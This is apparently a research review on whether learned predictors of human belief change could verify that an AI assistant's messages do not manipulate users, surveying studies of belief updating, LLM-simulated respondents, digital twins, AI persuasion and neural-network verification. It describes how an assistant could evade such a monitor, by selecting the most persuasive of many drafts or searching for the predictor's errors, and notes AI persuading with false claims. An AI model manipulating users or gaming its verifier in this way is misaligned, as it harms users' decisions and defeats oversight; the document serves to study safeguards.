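People who were nearly certain changed their beliefs much too much when the AI contradicted them, and people who were unsure changed theirs much too little. The gaps range from 13 to 25 percentage points, all larger than the insurance tolerance. When the AI agreed with an already extreme belief, people hardly changed it. The averages cover all participants, but the pattern was similar whether or not people had learned the AI's accuracy. Telling users how reliable an assistant is may therefore do little to change how they respond to it.

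These gaps do not measure irrationality, because the calculation treats the AI's recommendation as independent of the person's own judgment, although both were based on the same photograph. People may also have had good reason to doubt their initial beliefs, which were on the right side of 0.50 only 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 76.3 per cent for the AI. Someone who recognised this might sensibly abandon a confident guess. A forecast of b(m) still has to predict how far people's beliefs move, whether or not the change is reasonable.

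Kovach and colleagues compared three formulas on held-out data. The quasi-Bayesian rule resembles Mu and colleagues' equation and can over- or underweight both the prior and the evidence. The contraction rule moves beliefs a fixed fraction of the way towards a representative belief that agrees with the recommendation. Weighted inertial updating moves beliefs part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with the recommendation. Under this last rule, if "More likely Over 21" means a probability of at least 0.50 and people move halfway, a belief of 0.025 rises to about 0.26, 0.45 rises to 0.475, and 0.70 does not change.

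Both non-Bayesian rules predicted average beliefs better than the quasi-Bayesian one, even though inertial updating has one parameter and the quasi-Bayesian rule has three. A large, regular departure from Bayes does not always need a network to describe it. However, the non-Bayesian rules fit individuals less well. Only 46.7 per cent of participants passed the test for a point beyond which agreement no longer changes their belief.

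The experiment is also relevant to the claim that Bayesian models can fit anything. When Kovach and colleagues relaxed the restrictions on the quasi-Bayesian rule, it could fit almost any change from a belief strictly between 0 and 1. But under Bayes' rule, someone who is completely certain can never change their mind, and some participants who stated a belief of 0 or 1 did change theirs. A stated belief of 0 might really mean "very unlikely", but the non-Bayesian rules still predicted better when the researchers allowed for true beliefs slightly above 0 or below 1.

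### Half a step on average

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people revised their beliefs about an AI after seeing whether it had answered correctly. The simulated AI was right on 30 per cent of grammar questions, 60 per cent of travel-planning questions and 90 per cent of image questions. After each of ten trials per task, people reported how likely they thought it was to be right next time. Their beliefs moved about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribed, with a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be a full Bayesian update. Other ways of estimating how firmly people held their initial beliefs gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

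Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next. Under the study's benchmark, any carry-over is a failure of rationality. But a Bayesian who assumes that an assistant's abilities on different tasks are related would also carry something over, so whether this counts as a departure from Bayesian reasoning again depends on the modeller's assumptions.

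*The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3 per cent of reports had not changed. Among those that had, the slope was 0.949, close to a full Bayesian update. The average half-step was therefore partly a mixture of unchanged reports and nearly full updates. The people who changed their reports were not necessarily reasoning by Bayes' rule, because selecting only the changed reports can itself raise the slope.

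The researchers also looked for the updating rule that best described each of 656 ten-trial sequences. Their main comparison included only rules that predict a whole sequence from the person's starting belief and the AI's right and wrong answers. "No update" was the best description of 35.5 per cent. The next most successful rule fitted 26.1 per cent best:

new belief = old belief + α × (outcome − old belief),

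where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α differs between good and bad news. These shares are weak evidence about how people think. The selection method favours rules with few parameters, and "no update" has none. When the researchers simulated data from each of several rules, their method recovered "no update" 60 per cent of the time and the good-and-bad-news rule 40 per cent, but some of the others as little as 4 per cent.

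The insurance assistant could pass if everyone partly updates on a message, but fail if some people update fully and others not at all. Suppose a slanted message would move a Bayesian who accepts it at face value from 0.20 to 0.60, while the evidence warrants 0.43 and the limit is 0.53. If everyone moves halfway, they reach 0.40, which is within the limit. If some people don't move and the rest move all the way, the average may still be within the limit, but those who moved exceed it by 0.07. A learned predictor that outputs a full distribution could represent both groups, as could a hand-built rule that first predicts whether a belief will move and then how far.

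Both kinds of model would learn from reported beliefs. When a person leaves the slider where it was, their belief may not have changed, or they may have rounded to a familiar number or not bothered to report a small change. More reports of the same kind would help a network predict the slider's position, but a verifier couldn't use them to determine which of these had happened.

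## Does the accuracy carry over to persuasion by an AI?

In most experiments on gambles, bandits and number rules, people respond to a task that an experimenter has set. A guarantee against manipulation, however, concerns people who respond to an AI that chooses its own words. The evidence on this is more recent, and most of it comes from ordinary language models that researchers ask to answer as a survey respondent or a reader would. Little of it comes from networks built to predict beliefs.

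A predictor of persuasion can get right the direction of a message's effect (whether belief rises or falls), the average size of the effect across a group, or how one particular person will respond. In the insurance example, the direction is usually obvious, since nobody expects a slanted message to lower the user's belief in coverage. The requirement depends on the size of the effect, to within 0.10, and also on individual responses, because it protects every user.

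### Effects in survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask them all the same questions. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 such experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to simulate how representative Americans would respond to each text, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers. The predicted effects correlated with the actual ones at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that *Nature* has since published the research, led by Ashokkumar.

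*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found much the same for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so the ability had appeared within one generation of models.

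These correlations are impressive, but a correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, and it stays the same if every prediction doubles. Suppose three messages raise belief by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is 1, although every prediction is twice the true effect. A verifier could tolerate constant exaggeration, because it errs on the side of caution and a single correction would remove it. Errors that vary from message to message are worse, and there is some evidence of them. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) converted each human observation from a standard survey experiment into a prompt and applied the same statistical analysis to the models' answers. The models reproduced several of the directional effects, but the sizes of the effects, and how they differed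 between conditions, varied from model to model.

A correlation also depends on how much the experiments differ. The archive of Hewitt and colleagues covers many topics and kinds of text, so a forecaster can score well by telling strong treatments from weak ones. A verifier has to compare paraphrases of the same policy clause, and their effects will be much more alike. If the standard deviation of the true effects were a third as large, and the prediction errors were independent of them and stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.85 would fall to about 0.47.

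Effects that depend on who is reading are even harder to predict. *The AI interviewer*, which reviews this literature, reports that Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that changes with some other factor, as when a message persuades anxious readers but not calm ones. A requirement that covers every user depends on predicting interactions as much as main effects.

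Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used it to fine-tune the Socrates models. In studies not used in training, fine-tuning made the predictions of the strongest model, which has 14 billion parameters, 36 per cent more aligned with the distribution of people's responses. The Socrates models are the closest counterpart to Centaur for surveys and messages. But a model may match the distribution of responses better without better estimating how a message changes them.

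### Realistic answers and wrong effects

The example of the insurer's plain and slanted messages showed that a predictor could score well while missing the slant. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, looked for this problem in real data. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either were in a control group or received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change. Three language models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, all on scales of 0 to 100. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two simple regressions to the same outcomes.

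On individual answers, the language models missed by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, close to the regressions' 23.0 and 23.7. On treatment effects, the language models missed by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4. The regressions had the advantage of learning from people's actual answers, so the comparison doesn't show that language models forecast badly given the information they had. It does show that two models of human judgment can have similar errors on individual answers, the usual test, while one has twice the error on treatment effects, which a safety argument uses.

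Choosing a prompt because it predicts individual answers well can make predictions of treatment effects worse. Li and Ji looked for the prompts that best reproduced the answers of the control group, who had seen no treatment, as someone without experimental results would. The prompt that did this best gave the model answers from similar respondents. It reduced the individual error for all three models but increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the treatment-effect error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which asked the model to reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour, reduced the treatment-effect error in eight of the nine combinations but did not consistently reduce the individual error.

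The models also overstated the correlation between attitudes and actions. Belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at 0.11 among the human participants, but at 0.39 in simulations with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt based on psychological theory. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the treatments to argue the opposite way, the predicted attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. A verifier who needed to predict whether the user buys the plan, and not only what the user believes, would be relying on the simulation's less reliable predictions.

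All three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) are small and no longer recent, and larger models may well do better on both measures. Li and Ji found no consistent relationship between the two measures in two further experiments with 20,785 participants, but these experiments used the same pipeline and also concerned climate change.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that simulates a named individual from information about that person. If it worked, it would give the verifier b(m), this user's individual response to this message. The most thorough public test uses the dataset from *Twin-2K-500*, for which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, for an average of 2.42 hours per person. The survey included 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, along with replications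 of well-known experiments.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or to apply for a job. Each person's twin, a copy of GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in its prompt, answered the same questions. The table compares the twins with versions that had less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the response scale. The correlation between predicted and actual answers is calculated across people for each outcome, then averaged over outcomes.

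| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is modest, given that random answers score 0.629. Their answers were off by a quarter of the scale on average, two and a half times the tolerance in the insurance example. Asking each person more than two hours of questions improved accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, and did not improve it significantly over a model given only demographics.

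The correlations show that the extra answers did help to rank people. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each by 1. A twin might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order but still misses each by 1. Checking whether a person's belief exceeds a fixed limit makes no use of that order.

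The twins also differed too little from one another. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers had a smaller standard deviation than those of the people they stood for. This may be tolerable in a marketing survey, but the users who matter most for a safety requirement are those whom a slanted message moves furthest. These users are in the tail of the distribution, which the twins miss because they cluster near the middle.

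Some other findings are directly relevant to advice about an insurance plan. The twins tended to answer questions with correct answers perfectly, while the participants did not, so a twin might interpret an exclusion clause correctly when its human would not. The twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to keep whatever option is preselected) in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, presumably because GPT-4.1's training text included the classic result. The correlations were also lower when different participants saw different versions of a question, as they would if an assistant worded its message differently for each user.

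Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the earlier answers. The best variant reached a correlation of 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues suggest that this could be because Centaur is based on an older Llama model, or because of the format of the questions, so the result is weak evidence against training on behavioural data in general.

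### Which messages persuade?

Survey experiments usually compare a few texts that researchers wrote for the experiment, but a verifier needs to rank or score many messages on the same topic. Early attempts at this went badly. Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (2024) compared how far arguments by people and by several Claude models moved readers' opinions. The blog post *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's finding that persuasiveness scores assigned by a model "did not correlate well with human judgments", and asks whether human judgments correlate with one another. Only three people rated each argument in the data, and nearly all of them rated just one argument.

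Agreement between raters sets the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a predictor can reach. If the ratings that two people give the same argument correlate at r, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 3r/(1 + 2r), and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability. With r = 0.1, the reliability is 0.25, so even a model that predicted each argument's persuasiveness perfectly would correlate with the average ratings at only 0.5. Noisy ratings may therefore partly explain the failure that Anthropic reported, and a verifier would need ratings from many readers per message to get a meaningful score.

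A later study, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), shows more specifically where models misread persuasion. It uses an online forum where people post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster confirms whether a reply changed their view. The language models' judgments matched people's on the strongest cues but differed on subtler ones. Novel content and assertive language swayed people more, while the models gave more weight to staying close to the topic and to certain surface formatting. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A verifier using such a model would pass emotional messages too easily and flag messages with signs of credibility too often.

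A hybrid of psychological theory and machine learning may avoid some of these problems. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate messages on eight features taken from psychological experiments, then trained a random forest on the ratings to predict whether a message would change someone's belief. The two most useful features were epistemic emotion (feelings about knowledge, such as curiosity or surprise) and willingness to share the message. An auditor can see which features the forest uses, but the language model that rates the messages may share the biases just described.

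The best test of a simulated listener compares it with people's beliefs during a conversation, not only at the end. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people argue with GPT-5 about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid" and report their agreement after each of its messages. The belief traces fell into two clusters. The final shift towards GPT-5's side averaged 0.04 in a cluster of 44 people and 0.44 in a cluster of 40. In theaggregate of the second cluster, most of the shift came early, and beliefs then drifted back somewhat. As in the studies of how people revise their trust in an AI, few people were close to the overall average.

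Moore and colleagues compared three simulated listeners. The first was a language model prompted to play the part. The second was set up the same way but was also given a description of how the relevant beliefs depend on one another. The third was a hybrid. A language model splits each message into separate claims, which raise or lower the beliefs in a small linked network according to how strong and relevant each claim is. A language model then writes the reply.

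The first test compared each simulation with a person who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the hybrid and 0.145 for each of the others. Using another person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. The sample was small (76 people and one proposition), but if the result is typical, a simulation can predict a person about as well as someone with similar starting beliefs can, though the error still exceeds a tolerance of 0.10.

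The simulations differed sharply in another test, in which Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a program that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The hybrid moved 0.069 less under bare repetition than under GPT-5's arguments, while the two prompted models moved 0.076 and 0.098 more. One prompted model with an initial belief of 0.03 in government censorship of the internet did not move in response to GPT-5, but jumped to 0.92 when the program asserted the claim. When six persuaders competed, the repeating program ranked first or second at persuading the prompted models and last at persuading the hybrid. The real participants all talked to GPT-5, so we are assuming, safely enough, that bare repetition would not persuade people. A verifier who relied on the first test would have had no reason to prefer the hybrid, and could have concluded that a frontier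 model was a less dangerous speaker than a program that repeats one sentence.

### When the speaker is an AI

Much of the older data on persuasion comes from people trying to persuade other people. Whether those data cover an AI depends on how different an AI is as a persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of this difference, from four preregistered studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

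| Persuader | Shift in agreement relative to control (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14, depending on the analysis |

The debaters chose the proposals, researched them for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two studies exceeded the AI's average, and the highest was 9.9 points. A random forest trained on data from all these people could not have extrapolated to the AI's effect, because the data would contain no effect above about 10 points per persuader.

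Hackenburg and colleagues trace the difference mainly to quantity. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of persuaders, and once the researchers adjusted for it, being an AI made no significant difference. (They had told the AI to rely on information, a strategy that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had identified as the most effective.)

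This is encouraging for learned predictors because it suggests that one with the right input could extend from human speakers to an AI. But the input was chosen after the AI's results were known, and it does not explain all the results. Under human limits, the AI still made about 12 claims per conversation. The coached debaters made about 5, judging by the reported size of their improvement, but were just as persuasive. A predictor that counted claims would have wrongly rated the AI as more persuasive.

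Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated (r = 0.05) to participants' sense that their partner had made things up. In the insurance example, false claims would raise b(m) about as much as true ones without changing the warranted belief b*, so the excess could grow with every message.

The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Relative to the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Earlier research by some of the same authors found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, so the donation figures add evidence beyond the attitude results.

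A verifier could try to solve this by training on conversations with AIs. Hackenburg and colleagues have thousands of these conversations, with the change in attitude recorded for each, but UK AI Security Institute policy prevents them from sharing more than 24 example transcripts. One reason is personal data. Another is that annotated transcripts, which would improve the verifier's model of human judgment, could also help someone train a more persuasive AI.

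The collected conversations would also have to include some in which the AI was not instructed to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held spoken conversations with language models, and their opinions shifted relative to a control group even when the model had no instruction to push in either direction. An insurance assistant instructed only to explain a policy could have the same effect.

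### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift, a difference between the training situations and those in which someone uses the model, covers several changes that call for different evidence.

The most familiar kind of shift is to new people. Psych-101 leans towards Western, educated people, and Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for political moderates and people with higher education and income. In the climate experiment, differences between countries accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the models' error on individual answers but 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in their error on treatment effects, so checking individual answers in each country would have missed most of the problem. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions of experiments in real-world settings. Later reviews put the accuracy at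 about 78 per cent, and one of them, *Simulating Public Opinion*, adds that accuracy was lower for studies of gender and for non-Western settings. Users who know little about insurance and have the most to lose from bad advice are likely to be among those the models predict least accurately.

To predict persuasion by an AI, a model must generalize to new tasks, from gambles and button presses to reading advice. Centaur performed fairly well on new versions of laboratory tasks, but the twins no longer showed the default effect when the experiment was unfamiliar, and the fine-tuned Socrates models improved on unseen studies by training on 210 others of the same general kind. The model must also generalize to new speakers, from human persuaders to an AI, or from one AI to its successor, which may persuade by some means other than making many claims.

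These three kinds would arise even if the assistant had no control over the predictor's inputs. The assistant causes two more, one of them through its choice of messages. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can write many candidate replies and send the most persuasive one. A type of message that was rare in the predictor's training data can then become the type users usually receive. This can happen without any intention to deceive the predictor, which would raise separate problems.

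The other comes from the effect of past conversations on the audience. Someone who has talked to an assistant for months may trust it more, or have learned to discount it, and those who dislike it will have left. The assistant will also have partly shaped the starting beliefs of those who remain. In the studies of Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants whose initial agreement was low and 3.7 among those whose agreement was high (some of whom had little room to increase it), so the same speaker has a different effect once its audience has changed. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. A predictor trained on answers given straight after one conversation has no data on these longer-term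 changes.

### How much error a shift can add

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes the general point that a model that matches people well on one set of prompts may not match them well on another. There is a simple bound on how much worse the match can get, provided the new prompts are not too different from the old ones.

Write q(x) for the probability of input x in training, p(x) for its probability in deployment, and e(x) for the predictor's average error on x. An input here is a message together with whatever the predictor knows about the user. Suppose that deployment makes no input more than W times as likely as training did, so that p(x) ≤ W·q(x) for every x. Then

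Σ p(x)·e(x) ≤ W · Σ q(x)·e(x).

The left side is the average error in deployment, and the sum on the right is the average error in training. If the training error is 0.02 and W is 10, the error in deployment can reach 0.20, twice the 0.10 that the insurance requirement allows.

An ordinary situation can reach this worst-case bound. Suppose 90 per cent of the training messages are plain quotations, which the predictor gets exactly right, and 10 per cent are favourable paraphrases, for which it underestimates the user's belief by 0.20. The average error on the held-out test is then 0.02. If the deployed assistant sends only favourable paraphrases, each is ten times as common as in training, and the average error rises to 0.20, which the held-out test would not detect.

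Choosing among drafts is enough to produce such a ratio. If an assistant writes ten independent drafts that resemble the training messages and sends one, no message can become more than ten times as likely, because it must be among the ten drafts to be sent. W is therefore at most 10. With a hundred drafts the bound is 2.00, which is uninformative because a belief between 0 and 1 cannot be off by more than 1. A change in the audience can also raise the ratio. If one training user in ten was already confident of being covered, and after a year of conversations six in ten are, then W is 6 for that reason alone. If the choice of message and the mix of users vary independently, the ratios of 10 and 6 multiply to 60.

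The safety margin can shrink faster than in these figures. If the predictor puts a typical message 0.06 above the warranted belief, only 0.04 of the allowance remains for error, and with a training error of 0.02 the verifier can tolerate a W of at most 2. Even that training error is optimistic, since the best prompt that Li and Ji found still missed average treatment effects by 5.4 to 5.8 points, and the simulations of Moore and colleagues missed by 0.14. The bound also limits only the average error, and an average of 0.20 could mean an error of 0.20 on every message or 1.00 on a fifth of them.

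For an input that never occurs in training, q(x) is zero and no value of W works. The training average then contains no information about e(x), which could be anything up to 1. Taken literally, this applies to nearly every message longer than a few words, since exact wordings seldom recur. In practice, a verifier would group messages into types and assume that the predictor's error is similar within each type. That assumption is reasonable for two quotations of the same clause, but much less reasonable for a conversation with 37 claims if the longest in the training data had five.

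The bound also requires that people respond to a given input as they did in training. This condition can fail, as the laboratory students and online workers show by responding differently to similar gambles. In such a case W could be exactly 1 and the predictor would still be wrong, because the responses had changed even though the inputs had not. Including the user's history with the assistant in the input can restore the condition. But before deployment nobody has a year-long history with this assistant, so every input containing such a history has a training probability of zero.

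## What can be proved with a network that nobody can read?

Test data provide little evidence about a predictor's error on messages unlike any in the test. But a learned predictor is a mathematical function, so one might hope to prove things about it without collecting more data. Whether such proofs would help depends on what is opaque about the predictor.

People who call a neural network opaque may mean that nobody can foresee its output for an untried input. That difficulty is partly practical, because a trained network is an exactly specified function. Anyone who has its parameters can compute its output for one input, and can in principle calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs. People may also mean that nobody can say why the network predicts what it does, or where its predictions will be wrong. Limits on the output do not answer this, because whether a prediction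 is wrong depends on what people do.

### Bounding a network's output

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a tiny network with one input and two such units:

y = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose a verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Testing a thousand values of x would leave the values between them unchecked. Interval bound propagation instead sends the whole range of x through the network, one operation at a time. As x goes from −1 to 1, 2x + 1 goes from −1 to 3, so the first unit's output is between 0 and 3. The second unit's output is between 0 and 1. Their difference, y, must therefore lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct, but too loose to prove the 2.5 limit. y can't actually reach 3, because the first unit outputs 3 only when x = 1, and the second outputs 0 only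 when x is 0 or less.

Linear bounds are tighter because they depend on x. Over this range, ReLU(2x + 1) never rises above the line 1.5x + 1.5, and ReLU(x) never falls below the line x. So y is at most 1.5x + 1.5 − x = 0.5x + 1.5, which is at most 2, which proves the property. With well-chosen slopes, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.25.

Splitting the input range, or branching, removes the remaining slack. For x between −1 and 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, both units pass on their inputs, so y = (2x + 1) − x = x + 1, which is between 1 and 2. Together, the two halves give the true output range, 0 to 2.

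| Method | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds | −0.25 to 2 |
| Split at 0, intervals on both halves | 0 to 3 |
| Split at 0, linear bounds on the right half | 0 to 2 |

With enough branching, this procedure gives an exact answer for any ReLU network, because each unit either passes on its input or outputs 0. But each extra unit can double the number of combinations, and 300 units allow about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools use the bounds to discard most branches without examining them.

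### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools do this. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. One set of problems concerns networks with 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but in 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per problem.

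The largest network in the competition's overview is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Centaur is built on a language model with 70 billion, about 500 times as many. Architecture matters too, because language models are transformers, which contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than simple ReLU networks. For a benchmark of transformers that classify images, the α,β-CROWN team deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Verifiers must determine whether the classification stays the same when pixel values each change by at most 1/255. These figures come from one competition and do not show the limit of the research. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 preprint on work towards verifying large GPT models.

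One benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, does involve text, and its purpose is close to that of the insurance requirement. Its designers want guarantees that a chatbot will recognise when someone asks whether it is human, and that medical chatbots will not give harmful advice. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, which is a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the embeddings into two classes. To cover rewordings, the designers altered characters and words, had another language model paraphrase each sentence, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the resulting embeddings. The verifier must prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

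The proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the embeddings, so a paraphrase that nobody generated may land outside the box. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample found there may be one that no user could type. A proof about the insurance assistant would face both problems on a much larger scale. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ different 50-word messages, so the verifier would have to check regions rather than individual messages.

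For larger networks, some tools offer weaker guarantees. NNV, for example, includes a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses sampled cases to give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. This guarantee normally assumes that later inputs are generated in the same way as the samples, and an assistant that chooses its own messages can easily violate that assumption.

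The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one result from α,β-CROWN that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A longer-term aim of the competition is for tools to output proofs that other software can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool or whoever wrote it.

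All these limits may become less severe. Giving the assistant less freedom could also avoid them. If it could choose from only 5,000 approved messages, the verifier could run the predictor on every message for every type of user and would need no bounds. But even a complete description of the predictor's output is only part of a safety argument.

### The three steps of a guarantee

Let f(m) denote the belief the predictor forecasts after message m. As before, b(m) is the belief the user actually forms, b* is the belief the evidence warrants, and the limit on the excess is 0.10. The argument uses a safety margin, ε, to allow for the predictor's errors, and has three steps.

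1. For every allowed message m, the predicted excess is within the limit minus the margin: f(m) − b* ≤ 0.10 − ε.
2. For every allowed message m, the user's belief exceeds the prediction by no more than the margin: b(m) − f(m) ≤ ε.
3. Therefore, for every allowed message m, the real excess is within the limit: b(m) − b* ≤ 0.10.

Adding the first two inequalities gives the third, so the argument is valid. If the evidence warrants 0.43 and the margin is 0.04, the verifier must show that the predictor never forecasts a belief above 0.49, and must also have grounds to think that no user ends up more than 0.04 above the forecast. (Overestimates do no harm here, because the requirement is one-sided.)

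Neural network verification addresses only step 1, which is a statement about the network, and not step 2, which is an empirical claim about people. Suppose the predictor is deliberately bad and f(m) is 0.43 for every message. Step 1 is then trivial to prove for every message anyone could write, but the predictor ignores the message, so the whole risk of manipulation remains in step 2.

No proof about the network alone could establish step 2, because the same network can be accurate for one group of people and inaccurate for another. For example, the network that Thomas and colleagues trained on laboratory choices was far less accurate for online workers. Any theorem about its outputs holds regardless of which group it is predicting. To prove step 2 mathematically, one would need a second, more accurate model of people, and step 2 would have to be established for that model too.

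The margin ε has to cover the predictor's largest underestimate, and several of the learned models described so far were off by about 0.15 on average. With ε = 0.15, step 1 requires f(m) to be at least 0.05 below b*, which means at most 0.38 in the example. An assistant that honestly quotes the favourable clause would then fail if the predictor correctly forecast that its user would reach 0.43. To pass, it would have to leave users less confident than the evidence warrants. If the predictor is inaccurate, a margin large enough to cover its errors therefore sets a requirement that almost no useful assistant can meet.

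A Bayesian observer model makes step 1 much easier, since the verifier can often work out the model's highest prediction by hand, but it has no such advantage in step 2. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, an auditor could have read every term in the Bayesian calculation without learning how far people's beliefs would differ from its result.

### Does an explanation help with step 2?

Experiments can test step 2 on some messages, but the claim covers all of them, including any that the assistant finds by searching for the predictor's errors. An explanation of why the predictor works might justify extending the claim from the tested messages to the rest. For example, someone who knows that people can hold only about seven digits in memory can predict without an experiment that they will fail to recall 256. Centaur could often recall all 256, so it had apparently not learned this limit.

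*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour but denies that it is on a path to a theory of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, for example, or recall to improve as lists get longer. The paper argues that Centaur could be trained to reproduce either pattern, along with almost any other that has some statistical regularity. For a verifier, this means that nothing in the method rules out a disastrous response to an untested message.

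This is a fair description of the training method, but it is less damaging to the trained model. Once training stops, Centaur is a fixed function whose predictions can be wrong, as they were with 256 digits. Orr and colleagues themselves insist on distinguishing the training process from the frozen system it produces. They also point out that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for each choice in its training data, which suggests it could have memorised them all. But fine-tuning adjusted only the small added adapters. These still have about ten parameters per choice, but the model also predicted people whose data it had never seen.

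They also complain that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments that Centaur receives. In the original experiments, participants often saw pictures or had to respond quickly, so Centaur and the people it predicts were not doing the same task. This gap would be smaller for an insurance assistant, whose users read the same words as the predictor.

Da Pelo and colleagues describe the "ascription fallacy", which is the mistake of explaining a machine with the theory that explains people because its outputs match theirs. The inference fails because many different internal processes can produce the same outputs. For example, birds and aeroplanes both fly, but flapping wings do not explain how an aeroplane flies. This is a problem for step 2 because two processes can produce the same output for every tested message and different outputs for the next one.

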